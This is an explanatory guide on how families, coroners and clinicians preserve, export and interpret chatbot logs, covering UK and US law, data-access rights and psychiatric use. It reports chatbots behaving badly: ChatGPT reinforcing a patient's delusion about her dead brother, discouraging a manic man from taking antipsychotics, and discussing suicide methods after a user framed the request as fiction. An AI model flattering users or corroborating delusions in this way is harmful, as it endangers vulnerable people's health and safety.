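The British system works case by case, after a child's death. A coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths in England and Wales, can get help from Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can demand information from online services under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) describes a duty that took effect on September 30, 2025. Once a coroner gives Ofcom certain information about a child's death, it must send a data preservation notice to the relevant regulated services, and it may also send one to certain others. The notice requires the provider to keep its information about the child's use of the service. Obtaining that information takes a separate step, for which Ofcom can issue a Coroner Information Notice.

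This arrangement depends on a coroner thinking of it in time. Section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to remove that weakness by making the first step compulsory. Campaigners call the change Jools' Law, after Jools Sweeney, a 14-year-old from Gloucestershire who died in 2022. His mother, Ellen Roome, has campaigned for bereaved parents to see their children's online data. The new section keeps the data in existence but gives parents no right to it, and what they can obtain is a separate question. In England and Wales the process will work like this:

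1. A senior coroner learns that the body of a child aged 5 to 17 is in the coroner's area.
2. The coroner notifies Ofcom within five working days.
3. Ofcom sends data preservation notices to the services concerned.
4. Each provider keeps the child's data for six months from the date of its notice.

The coroner doesn't have to notify Ofcom if they decide that the death doesn't call for an investigation, as with many deaths from a known illness, or if they are satisfied that the child's use of internet services is of no relevance to the death. The second exception is fairly hard to meet, because a coroner who merely doubts that the child's phone matters must still notify Ofcom. It will still work badly if a coroner takes a death for a simple accident and never learns that the child had been talking to a chatbot.

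Five working days should normally be soon enough to save chats that a provider deletes after 30 days, but holidays lengthen the period. A coroner who learned of a death on Christmas Eve 2026 would have until January 5. Some logs, such as Gemini's temporary chats, will be deleted sooner than that whatever the coroner does.

The six-month hold replaces a one-year hold, which still applies outside England and Wales. A shorter hold makes sense if Ofcom will send notices after far more deaths, many of them unrelated to the internet. Inquests can take longer than six months, though, so parents should ask the coroner well before the hold ends whether the data will still be kept.

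By late July 2026, the only part of section 247 in force was a technical provision, effective June 29, about how ministers may write the accompanying regulations. The duty to notify Ofcom and the six-month period did not yet have a start date. Anyone dealing with a death now should check whether these have taken effect. If not, the older arrangement applies, and relatives should ask the coroner to contact Ofcom at once. The notices don't help when an adult dies.

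### Which chatbots the UK notices reach

Many chatbots may fall outside this system, because Ofcom's duty concerns services that the Online Safety Act regulates. The Act covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where people can come across what other users post. Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), say in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that a generative AI service is unregulated if it draws replies only from its own model and doesn't let users share anything.

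Character.AI probably counts as a user-to-user service because people publish characters there for others to talk to. A general chatbot that searches the web may count as a search service, but it is less clear that a notice would cover a long private conversation in which it never searched. A simple companion app that answers from its own model is outside the Act. Ofcom's power to send notices to "certain others" might help in some cases, but a family would be unwise to rely on it to reach a company otherwise outside the Act.

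Two sets of regulations could change this. Ministers plan to list the kinds of service that will automatically get a notice when the coroner doesn't know, or can't find out in time, which services the child used. They have made sure the list can refer to outside research on what is popular with children, so that it stays current. The list would help parents who didn't know their child used a particular app, but it wouldn't cover chatbots that the Act leaves unregulated.

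Ministers proposed a second power, to bring unregulated AI services under the Act by regulation. It is mainly meant to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of chatbots to commit serious offenses. It would also let ministers give Ofcom powers over these services similar to those it already has, including powers to gather information. A duty to block illegal content would not by itself stop a companion app from deleting a dead child's chats, so the regulations would have to extend the rules on children's deaths to chatbots, expressly or in some equivalent way, before a coroner could rely on those rules.

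In the meantime, parents can tell the coroner's office within the first few days which chatbots the child used and under what username or email address. They can also write to the companies directly. Under GDPR, living users in the UK or the EU can ask a company to restrict their data instead of erasing it when they need it for a legal claim. Someone recovering from a psychotic episode could use this right to keep a log that the company no longer needs. In the UK, the right ends when the person dies.

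### What a US family can do at once

An American family can start by sending the company a preservation letter, which says that a legal claim is likely and lists the records to keep. A relative can send one, though a lawyer's letter will probably get more attention. The letter alone doesn't compel the company to keep anything, but the duty to preserve records begins when a company knows, or should know, that they may be relevant to a future lawsuit, and the letter makes it hard to claim ignorance. If the company then lets the log be deleted, a federal judge can take steps to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive the family of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavorable to the company. State courts, which hear many wrongful death claims, have their own rules.

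This approach has limits. OpenAI kept deleting chats during the nearly 16 months between the Times's letter and Wang's order. But the Times was asking about every user's conversations, and OpenAI's main answer was that it could not pick out the ones that mentioned Times articles. A request about one person's account is much easier to carry out, so a company would struggle to defend ignoring it.

A useful letter identifies the account and covers more than the messages:

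- Give the name, email address, phone number and username on the account, and the rough dates of use.
- Ask the company to suspend deletion of chats, including temporary chats and any that the user has already deleted but the company has not yet cleared.
- Name the memory file, uploaded files, metadata, safety flags and summaries, and reviewers' notes.
- Ask for written confirmation, with the date on which the company stopped deletion.

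If the person used an app built on another company's model, the app's developer and the model provider should each get a letter asking them to keep the conversation logs. The family should keep the phone and computer as they are and leave the account open. If a company refuses or doesn't answer, a lawyer can sue and ask a judge to order it to keep the logs.

A letter asking a company to preserve chats is weakest when nobody is considering a legal claim. The father of a hospitalized adult, for example, can ask the company to keep his son's chats until the son is well enough to decide about them. The company might agree, but it has no clear duty to do so unless a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable.

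Under the Stored Communications Act, police and other government agencies can require a provider to preserve the records it already holds for 90 days while they seek a warrant or other legal process. They don't need a judge's approval for the request and can renew it for another 90 days. The request doesn't cover messages created after it arrives, and it doesn't let police read the preserved records. It is not settled whether the law covers chatbot companies, but a company that gets a formal police request has little reason to keep deleting the records.

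Relatives can't make a preservation request themselves, so they have to persuade a detective to do it. A county medical examiner's office may also be able to, since the law refers to government agencies generally. When a death looks like a straightforward suicide, the police may close the file within days and see no reason to make the request. Relatives should ask at the first meeting, bring the account details, and send the company their own letter the same day. They should also note when the 90-day preservation period ends, because the company can return to its ordinary deletion schedule if nobody renews the request or obtains a warrant by then.

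## How users export their logs and who can act for them

A user who can still open the account can get the log without a lawyer or a court. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users download their history, and a willing user can share the copy with a doctor or relative. This is usually the quickest way for anyone outside the company to see a log. It works badly if the user has deleted the important chats, and it may not work at all if the user is too ill to request a copy.

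### Requesting and opening a copy

| Service | Where the user asks | What arrives | Wait and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Settings, then Data controls, then Export data | ZIP file with a viewer, the conversations and other account data | Up to 7 days; the link then works for 24 hours |
| Claude | Settings, then Privacy, then Export data | Conversations, account data and voice recordings shared with Anthropic | Usually a short delay; the link works for 24 hours and perhaps only once |
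| Gemini | Google Takeout, then My Activity, then Gemini Apps | Archive containing an HTML file, which opens in a browser | Usually the same day, sometimes several days; the link works for 7 days |
| Replika | A written request to the company | A copy, in no stated format | One month under GDPR |

ChatGPT's export is the easiest to read. The conversations are in JSON, a text format meant for programs, but the export includes a viewer. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* tells users to unzip the file, open index.html in a browser and choose the unzipped folder. A mother whose son has given her his export could then search it for "pills" without knowing anything about data formats. The viewer runs on her computer and uploads nothing.

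The download link expires after 24 hours, which can cause trouble in a crisis. If a woman requests her export on Thursday and goes into hospital on Saturday without her phone, a link that arrives on Sunday will probably expire before she sees it. Someone who can't sign in can use OpenAI's web form, the Privacy Portal, but may still need access to the account's email inbox or phone number to prove ownership. This check offers little protection if someone else can unlock the phone. A controlling husband who knows his wife's passcode could request years of her chats and delete the notification.

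Users can export their Claude data from the website or the desktop program, but not from the phone apps. According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, the export leaves out the original files that the user uploaded. If a patient uploaded a discharge letter and asked Claude about it, his psychiatrist would get the questions and answers but not the letter. On a Team or Enterprise plan, members can export their own chats only if an owner of the account allows it, but the Primary Owner can export everyone's.

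Users can export their Gemini chats by selecting "My Activity", according to Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*. The box marked "Gemini" covers only Gems, which are customized versions of the chatbot, so a user who selects only that box gets no conversations. The University of Michigan's *Google* help page says the chats arrive as an HTML file. For a single conversation, Williams College's *Saving Gemini Chats* suggests exporting it to a Google Doc, which is simpler.

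Even a complete Gemini archive may be hard to follow. Krausality's *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025), a blogger's account, found that the JSON version consisted of individual questions and replies with no titles or conversation IDs, which made it impossible to reliably reconstruct a long conversation. Google may have fixed this since.

The *Privacy Policy* of Replika, a companion app for adults, describes no export button, but users can ask for a copy of their data if the law where they live gives them that right. The company keeps text messages for 24 months and photos, videos and voice messages for 12, so a copy requested in December 2026 would normally go back no further than December 2024. *Replika Export*, a browser extension from an independent developer on the Chrome Web Store, copies the chats, diary and memories. Using it is quicker than writing to the company, but the user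 has to trust the developer's software with the whole log.

Character.AI has an "Export data" control under Settings, Account and then "Manage Account & Data", according to Martisiute's *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide*. Users should export their logs now, before the bankruptcy sale closes, especially teenagers, whose accounts will not move to the buyer.

### What an export leaves out and whether a formal request brings more

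An export can't bring back deleted chats, and OpenAI's warning about this makes no exception for the 30 days when the company may still hold a copy. A user who regrets deleting a chat should therefore ask OpenAI to preserve it, as well as requesting an export.

An export may include only part of the chatbot's memory of a user. The memory entries that Dash and colleagues counted were inside the exported conversations, so a clinician could look there for what the chatbot had saved and when. The running summary that ChatGPT builds from many conversations is less likely to appear, since it doesn't belong to any one of them.

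Article 15 of GDPR gives users more than the export button does. They are entitled to a copy of their personal data and to information such as why the company holds it and who has received it. The company normally has a month to answer, or up to three for complicated requests, and the first copy is free. Users don't have to give a reason, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld this right in 2023 for a patient who suspected his dentist of mistakes and wanted his records to pursue a claim.

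The right probably covers safety flags and reviewers' notes too, because in 2017 the same court decided that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. A company could still withhold details that would expose trade secrets or other people's data, and it might argue that revealing how it scores risk would help people evade it.

Article 20, the right to data portability, is narrower. It lets people get a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided to a company and move it to another service. EU regulators count activity that a service observes as "provided", but not conclusions that the company draws from it. A user's messages therefore clearly qualify, while a risk score based on them does not. It is less clear whether the chatbot's replies qualify.

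California's consumer privacy law entitles residents to the specific pieces of personal information that a large business has collected about them, normally within 45 days. Personal information includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends" or behavior, and the state's attorney general has said that this covers inferences a business generates itself. A Californian could therefore argue that it includes a suicide-risk score. Elsewhere in the United States, the right depends on the state.

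A formal request may return little more than the export button does. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected data from European volunteers who had used their right of access. Their copies contained profile details, conversations, a list of shared conversations, ratings of replies, and files. Dash and colleagues describe similar contents, and neither source mentions safety flags or reviewers' notes. The volunteers presumably didn't ask for these by name, so this doesn't show that OpenAI would refuse to provide them. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) examined what major online services sent back in 2023 and found that none met every requirement. A user who wants the safety records should list them individually, along with the memory file and any record of staff opening the chats. If the company ignores part of the request,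 the user should complain to the data protection regulator.

### Links, excerpts and screenshots

Most people who want to show someone a chat will send part of it. A ChatGPT shared link lets anyone who has it open a copy of one conversation as it stood when the user made the link. In 2025, some shared chats appeared in Google results because users had ticked an option that made the chats discoverable. OpenAI then withdrew the option.

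A partial copy can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a man shows his wife a screenshot in which the chatbot urges him to call a crisis line. She is relieved, but she doesn't see that twenty messages later he told the chatbot he was writing a story and it discussed suicide methods. An excerpt can also make a conversation look worse than it was, as when a relative sends a doctor one horrifying reply without the fictional setup the user had written that afternoon. A useful excerpt includes the messages before and after the worrying one, the date, and the user's earlier conversations on the same subject.

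A user can edit a question or ask the chatbot to try again, perhaps until it agrees with them. The screen and a shared link show one version, but ChatGPT's raw export has normally kept the discarded ones too. A clinician may learn more from five attempts at the same question than from the answer the patient kept.

Some exports also include text that the user never saw. Google's *Export Gemini data*, written for administrators, explains that Gemini produces three drafts for each prompt and shows one by default, but the administrator's export contains all three. Someone reading that file could blame a draft the user never saw.

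### How to tell an edited file from an original

HTML and JSON files are plain text, so anyone with a basic editor can change a reply or remove a question. Screenshots are even easier to fake. Close inspection may reveal a clumsy edit, such as a reply timestamped before the message it answers, but it won't reveal a careful one.

The best way to check an exported log is to compare it with the company's copy. The user can sign in on the clinician's computer and compare the conversation with the file, or request a fresh export and compare message IDs and times. This works only while the account still holds the chat. The user should keep the original ZIP and the email that came with it, and can also record the file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters a character. A hash taken in March can show that nobody has altered the file since then, but not that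 the file was genuine to begin with.

The user's devices may supply independent evidence. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (Shahid and Imteaj, 2025) used standard forensic tools to look for chat logs, metadata and cached data that the program left on a computer. The possibility of finding such data is another reason not to reset the computer, though a family would probably need an expert to look for it.

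Companies could make logs much easier to check. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, propose a system in which the company records every new message, regenerated reply, deletion and share as a change to the state of the whole account. Cryptographic fingerprints link these records so that later tampering can be detected. A user could share one part and let the recipient check it against the record. The user's devices would also compare the histories they received. If the company had sent different ones to a phone and a laptop, the mismatch would be evidence it couldn't plausibly deny. Chatbot companies would have to adopt the system first, and it still could not show who was typing.

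### When the user cannot decide

Unlike someone in a coma, a person in acute psychosis or mania can often ask for an export, and may also be able to delete the log or post it online. Whether others should act on the request depends on the person's decision-making capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made.

In England and Wales, people have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. US states use broadly similar tests. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice doesn't prove otherwise. A man with mania may be able to decide whether to show his nurse last night's conversation but unable to weigh the consequences of publishing three years of chats. Staff should ask the patient first, even on a locked ward. A patient who can't decide on Monday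 may be able to by Friday, and a preservation request can protect the log until then.

If waiting isn't safe, the question is who has the authority to act for him.

- **An authorized agent** is someone the user has asked to make privacy requests. California law provides for agents, but a business can ask for signed permission and for the user to confirm it directly, which an unconscious user can't do.
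- **Someone with a power of attorney** holds a document, signed while the user had capacity, that lets them act for the user. It must be a type that remains valid after the user loses capacity. In California it removes the need for the user to confirm the request.
- **A guardian** is someone a court appoints when the user can no longer decide. California calls this person a conservator, and in England the equivalent is a deputy.

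Nearly every US state has adopted a version of a uniform law on access to digital assets. Under this law, an agent can generally get the content of electronic communications only if the power of attorney expressly grants authority over it. A general power to manage "all my affairs" may not be enough. Guardians don't get the content by default either, so they should request it when they apply to the court. It is not settled whether messages to a chatbot count as electronic communications under this law. If they don't, access may be easier.

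A health care proxy, which lets someone make medical decisions for a patient, doesn't by itself oblige OpenAI to do anything. British law has no specific rule on who may make an access request for an adult who lacks mental capacity. The UK data regulator advises that it is reasonable to assume that an attorney or deputy who manages the person's property and affairs has that authority.

Company practice is harder to establish. Replika says it requires agents to confirm their identity and authority. The export pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't explain how an attorney or guardian can request logs, so a representative would have to send proof of authority to the company's privacy or legal team and expect delay. Companies have some reason to be cautious, because they can't easily detect forged documents and can't undo a disclosure.

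Court proceedings can take weeks, and guardianship restricts a person's freedom far more than reading a log requires. If a patient has taken an unknown drug and his chats might identify it, his doctors need an answer within the hour. GDPR allows but does not require a company to disclose health data to protect the life of someone who can't consent. Checking the patient's unlocked phone would be faster, though hospital staff would need their own legal justification.

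Replika's maker may delete the account of someone who has never bought anything and hasn't used the app for 12 months. It tries to email a warning at least 60 days before, but this won't help if nobody is reading the patient's email.

### Advance statements

Patients with a recurring illness can plan for some of this while they are well. Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues propose such a plan for chatbots in *Delusions by design?*. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, describes what the patient, ideally with a clinician, would write into the chatbot's instructions:

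- themes that have appeared in the patient's past delusions
- early warning signs in thinking, mood and behavior
- permission for the chatbot to intervene gently if these return
- a message from the patient to their future self, for the chatbot to show in moments of doubt

Suppose a woman's last two episodes began with three nights of little sleep and a belief that number plates carried messages for her. If she mentions number plates at 4 a.m., the chatbot could stop speculating with her and show her the note she wrote asking herself to call her nurse. The *Delusions by design?* abstract also mentions regular check-ins and safeguards for escalating a crisis.

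*The Agony of Opacity* (2025) links this idea to the advance directives that community crisis services use, in which people record how they want to be treated in a crisis. One purpose is to avoid an unwanted call to the police. Taken together, trials of crisis plans for people with psychosis and bipolar disorder have found fewer compulsory admissions, though the largest trial found no clear effect. The chatbot version is still a proposal, which Morrin and colleagues based on 17 cases reported in the news. One weakness is that a patient who is becoming unwell can delete the instructions or switch to another chatbot.

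The proposal, as Sapatkin describes it, covers how the chatbot should respond but not who may read the log. It should probably cover both, because the patient is already discussing warning signs with someone she trusts. She could name a reader and specify which weeks of the log they may see, for what purpose, and under what condition, such as a hospital admission. But a chatbot company has no clear duty to follow a note in its chatbot's settings, so the patient would also need a power of attorney that expressly covers the content of her chats, and a copy of the statement in her medical notes.

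#### Changed wishes

A woman who in March named her sister to act for her may say in October that her sister is part of a plot against her. If she has capacity in October, her current wish should prevail. If she doesn't, English law requires anyone deciding for her to consider both her past and present wishes, so neither is decisive on its own.

The statement can handle this by setting separate rules for preserving the log and reading it. The company could keep the log even if she objects during an episode, since she can delete it once she recovers. Nobody can undo her sister's reading of it, so a sensible default would be that her objection stops her sister from reading the log unless a clinician outside the family concludes that she lacks capacity and that the log is needed to prevent serious harm. She could choose a stricter or looser rule in March.

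#### Pressure from relatives

Relatives may have too much influence over what goes into the statement. A 24-year-old who is about to leave hospital and has nowhere to live except with his parents may agree to anything they ask, including access to his chats. He may have discussed his parents, his sexuality or abuse at home in those chats.

The clinician should discuss this part with him alone and present "nobody" as a normal answer. He should be able to name a friend or his nurse instead of a relative, exclude subjects or dates, and cancel the permission without his parents finding out. The permission should expire after about a year, because a choice he made in the week of his discharge may not suit him once he has his own flat.

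## How clinicians obtain, read and record a patient's log

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) treated Ms. A, a 26-year-old woman who had come to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. They obtained her ChatGPT log and could see how the belief developed (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025, *You're Not Crazy*).

The patient worked in medicine, took an antidepressant and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had never had psychosis or mania. Badly short of sleep after being on call, she started using GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Along with everyday questions, she asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot about this. Several hours later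 she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

Clinicians could have learned most of that by interviewing her on the ward. The log added the order of events and both sides of the conversation. ChatGPT had warned Ms. A that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But she gave it more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It also listed traces of his life online, wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life", and assured her that she was not crazy. A patient who remembers this as the night ChatGPT found her brother may leave out both the warning and her own instruction. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, Pierre said the idea arose only during the night of heavy chatbot use and had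 no precursor.

Clinicians can't tell from the log whether Ms. A would have become psychotic without the chatbot. She had a mood disorder, was taking a stimulant, had hardly slept, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later, after her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she lost sleep again while traveling and the delusions returned. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. This suggests that her vulnerability did not depend on the chatbot.

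In López González's UCSF article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of Ms. A's psychiatrists, describes three ways heavy chatbot use may be related to psychosis. It may be a symptom of the illness, just as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It may cause psychosis in someone who was not predisposed to it. Or it may make an illness that was already coming start sooner or be more severe. Ms. A's log is compatible with all three, and only a comparison of many patients, such as the log study UCSF and Stanford are planning, could begin to distinguish them. Pierre and colleagues still conclude that ChatGPT helped to form her delusions. That seems right as an account of what she came to believe, but much less certain as an explanation of why she fell ill.

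A log can help with treatment even if the cause stays unknown. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department in London after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol and then sleeping about five hours in six nights. He refused the antipsychotic olanzapine and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. A transcript he later gave Shah and Morrin shows that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking olanzapine. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". A doctor who had read that reply on the day would have known which argument to answer, and could have pointed out that the same chatbot had told the man to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

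The transcript covers only one conversation. The man never asks ChatGPT in it to be so supportive, but he may have done so in another chat whose transcript Shah and Morrin did not have. They think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness.

### Asking, reading together and taking a copy

Most clinicians will learn about a log only if they ask. Saba and Weeks (2026), in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (JAMA Psychiatry), want questions about AI to become as ordinary as questions about sleep or alcohol. They argue that clinicians "already have the skills these conversations require" (quoted in Center for Deployment Psychology, *By the Numbers*, 2026). Saba described how to ask in an interview for Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question*. The therapist mentions that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support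 and asks whether the patient has tried it. If so, the therapist asks what helped, then what was unhelpful or troubling, and offers to explain the risks, including that many companies train their models on these conversations. Saba hopes patients will eventually bring the conversations themselves to therapy sessions.

Few patients mention their chatbot use unprompted. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) reports a national survey from November 2025 in which 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those users, 63.3 percent had told nobody. Users were also more likely than other young people to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so many of them probably saw a doctor without mentioning the chatbot.

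Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, had told his therapist that he was not having suicidal thoughts. His conversations with ChatGPT contained more than 200 mentions of suicide, according to court filings cited in Psychiatric Times' *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025). The article, by the psychiatrist Steven Hyler, suggests asking patients directly whether they have told a chatbot things they have not told their clinician or family. A patient determined to conceal his plans can answer no, but others may find this question easier to answer truthfully than one about suicide, because they can say that they confided in a chatbot before saying what they told it.

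*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) offers a longer interview under five headings: AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Under "reality and risk", for example, a clinician would find out whether the chatbot had influenced a decision about medication. Nobody has yet validated the framework, and Hudon and colleagues present it as a teaching aid, not a screening test.

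A clinician who asks a patient about her chatbot conversations gets her account of them, with its gaps. If the patient opens a conversation on her own phone and they read and discuss it together, the clinician sees the exact words on both sides without keeping a copy. Taking a full copy gives the clinic months or years of timestamped messages.

For most patients, reading the log together is the best of these options. The clinician can watch how the patient reacts, which matters because, as Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, nobody can reliably infer a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can type nearly the same sentence when one is agitated and the other is calm, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Hyler's advice to treat a patient's questions to a chatbot about suicide methods as "direct evidence of risk"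 therefore needs some care. Such a question calls for a full risk assessment that day but can't replace one, and a log without such questions shouldn't reassure anybody.

Reading the log with the patient can also do harm. A man who is still manic may reread the chatbot's praise and believe it again, so it may be better to wait until he has slept normally for a week, unless the doctors urgently need to know what he took.

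A full copy is worth the trouble when timing matters or the patient's memory is unreliable, such as after an overdose or in a first episode of psychosis. Suppose a student tells her psychiatrist that she has been sleeping well, but her export shows that she sent messages between 2 and 5 a.m. on eleven of the last fourteen nights. The psychiatrist could consider a different diagnosis based on those times alone, without reading any of the messages.

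### What health records capture without logs

Two research teams have searched patients' health records for mentions of chatbots. One worked in the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services cover about 1.4 million residents. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes the Danish team's methods. The other worked at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and published its findings in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026).

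| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to mid-April 2026 |
| Patients whose records the team searched | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Search | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings | AI-related keywords, keeping only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder |
| Patients left after screening | 126, from 181 notes | 73, from 187 encounters |
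| Apparent harm | 38 patients | 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened psychosis |

Two of the Danish researchers read every note separately and settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 38 patients who appeared to have been harmed, 11 had worse delusions, six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five had used a chatbot to fixate on calories. The team also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to learn about their symptoms or ease loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

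At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients with worsened psychosis were in their first psychotic episode. So were 3 of the 17 patients whose chatbot use was neutral, such as searching for recipes, and 8 of the 28 who had worked AI into a delusion without any recorded chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues infer that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. The figures fit this, but staff may also take a fuller history from new patients and so hear about chatbot use more often.

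Neither team can show that chatbots made anyone worse, and both undercount. Staff in the Danish services don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes include only what patients happened to mention. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led that study, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, and thinks part of the rise over time reflects staff becoming more alert. The 126 Danish patients amount to about one in 430. Even allowing for differences in country and age, that rate is hard to reconcile with a survey in which nearly one young American in five had asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

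The Vanderbilt team found worsened psychosis in 0.013 percent of patients receiving mental health care and says this "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. The agreement is weaker than that suggests. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about five times Vanderbilt's figure. Its other estimate, 0.01 percent, is a share of messages, not people.

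The researchers also had little evidence of how the harm happened. The Vanderbilt team sorted its 28 cases by the chatbot's role. In 18 it amplified existing symptoms, in six it became the object of a delusion, and in three it set off symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted no category. The team put no cases in a further category, "coauthor", for a chatbot that develops a harmful story with the patient through repeated exchanges. Ms. A's night with ChatGPT looks much like coauthorship, but a progress note on her admission might have mentioned only a delusion about ChatGPT and her brother. Doctors rarely write down who introduced which idea, so a search of their notes will seldom identify a chatbot as a coauthor. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs.

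### The log in the patient's chart

A US clinician who reads a chat on a patient's phone must keep what she learns confidential, but she has no copy of the log unless she saves some of it. What she saves may become part of the "designated record set", which HIPAA gives patients a right to see. According to the rule's text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the set includes the provider's medical and billing records and any other records the provider uses, even in part, to make decisions about the patient.

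If a psychiatrist copies three of a patient's messages into the chart, they become part of the record. If she saves the complete export in a separate folder and raises his lithium dose because of something in it, the export is probably part of the record too. The official commentary on HIPAA, reprinted by Bricker Graydon, extends the right of access to any health information used to make decisions about a person. If the patient emails an export that nobody opens, HIPAA protects its confidentiality, but it is less clear whether it is part of the record.

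Once a log is in the patient's designated record set, the patient can ask for a copy, with the limited exceptions mentioned in HHS's *What personal health information do individuals have a right under HIPAA*. The clinic normally has 30 days to provide it. The clinic can refuse if a clinician judges that access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety. The patient can then ask for another professional to review the refusal.

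A patient also loses control of a conversation once it is copied into his chart. He can delete it from ChatGPT, but HIPAA gives him no right to have it deleted from the chart, and state laws generally require clinics to keep records for years. A later doctor or an insurer checking a claim may see it. Many clinics also publish notes to an online portal as soon as a clinician signs them, so a wife who knows her husband's portal password could read a quotation from a chat in which he discussed leaving her. A one-line summary is usually enough for the chart, such as "ChatGPT advised against olanzapine; patient stopped it on 4 March".

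Once a log is in the patient's chart, people acting for the patient can request it from the hospital, even if they can't get it from the company. Holland & Hart's *Guide to Patient Access* explains that a personal representative, generally someone with legal authority to make the patient's health care decisions, can also see the designated record set. A woman who is her brother's health care proxy can therefore ask the hospital for the copy in his chart, if the request falls within her authority. Patients should know this before they hand over an export.

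Sometimes a relative brings the log. HIPAA does not stop a clinician from listening to a worried wife or accepting her printout of her husband's chats. But if the clinician uses the printout in the husband's care, the husband can ask to see it and will probably work out who took it from his laptop. The clinic may withhold information it received from someone other than a health provider under a promise of confidentiality, if releasing it would reveal the source. So before taking the pages, the clinician should settle with the wife whether to promise her confidentiality.

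#### Psychotherapy notes

HIPAA protects psychotherapy notes much more strongly than other records. Military Health System's *Psychotherapy Notes* (2019) defines them as notes that document or analyze the conversation in a counseling session and that a mental health professional keeps separate from the rest of the record. Patients have no right under HIPAA to see these notes, and most disclosures need the patient's specific written permission.

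A chat log does not fit this definition, because a conversation with ChatGPT is not a counseling session and no professional wrote the log. If a therapist and her patient discuss a chat in a session, her private reflections on that discussion can qualify, provided she files them separately. Filing the log with those notes does not protect it, because, according to Holland & Hart, patients can still access the underlying health information even when they cannot access the notes made from it.

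The definition of psychotherapy notes also excludes medication, test results and any summary of diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan or progress. If a therapist reads in a log that her patient has stopped his medication and is hearing voices, she has to chart both facts where his other clinicians can find them. The protection for psychotherapy notes does not apply when a therapist defends a malpractice suit brought by the patient, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Psychotherapy notes provision* (2002). Whether a court can demand the notes in other cases depends partly on the legal privilege for therapy, a separate rule.

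#### Telling relatives and preventing serious harm

HIPAA allows a clinician to share information with a relative who is involved in the patient's care if the patient agrees or, given the chance, doesn't object. If the patient is unconscious or too ill to decide, the clinician can share what she judges to be in the patient's best interests. In either case, she may share only what is relevant to the relative's role in the care. A father who will be looking after his son at home may need to know that the son has been asking a chatbot about overdoses and that the family should lock up its medicines, but he doesn't need to read what the son wrote about him.

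HIPAA also lets a clinician disclose information without consent to someone reasonably able to prevent a serious and imminent threat, if she believes in good faith that the disclosure is necessary to prevent it. The California Supreme Court's 1976 *Tarasoff* decision concerned a patient who told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later did so. After that decision, many states came to require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, while others only permit it. Some states also protect mental health records more strictly than HIPAA does.

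A log complicates judgments about danger and confidentiality. Suppose a therapist reads a four-month-old chat in which her patient described following his former girlfriend home. The danger may have passed, or he may still be a threat but no longer write about it. The therapist has to ask him about it and assess the current danger, as she would if he had told her himself. If she reads that someone is abusing a child, she will generally have to report it even if he objects. She should explain these limits on confidentiality before he shows her the log, because he may not remember everything in it.

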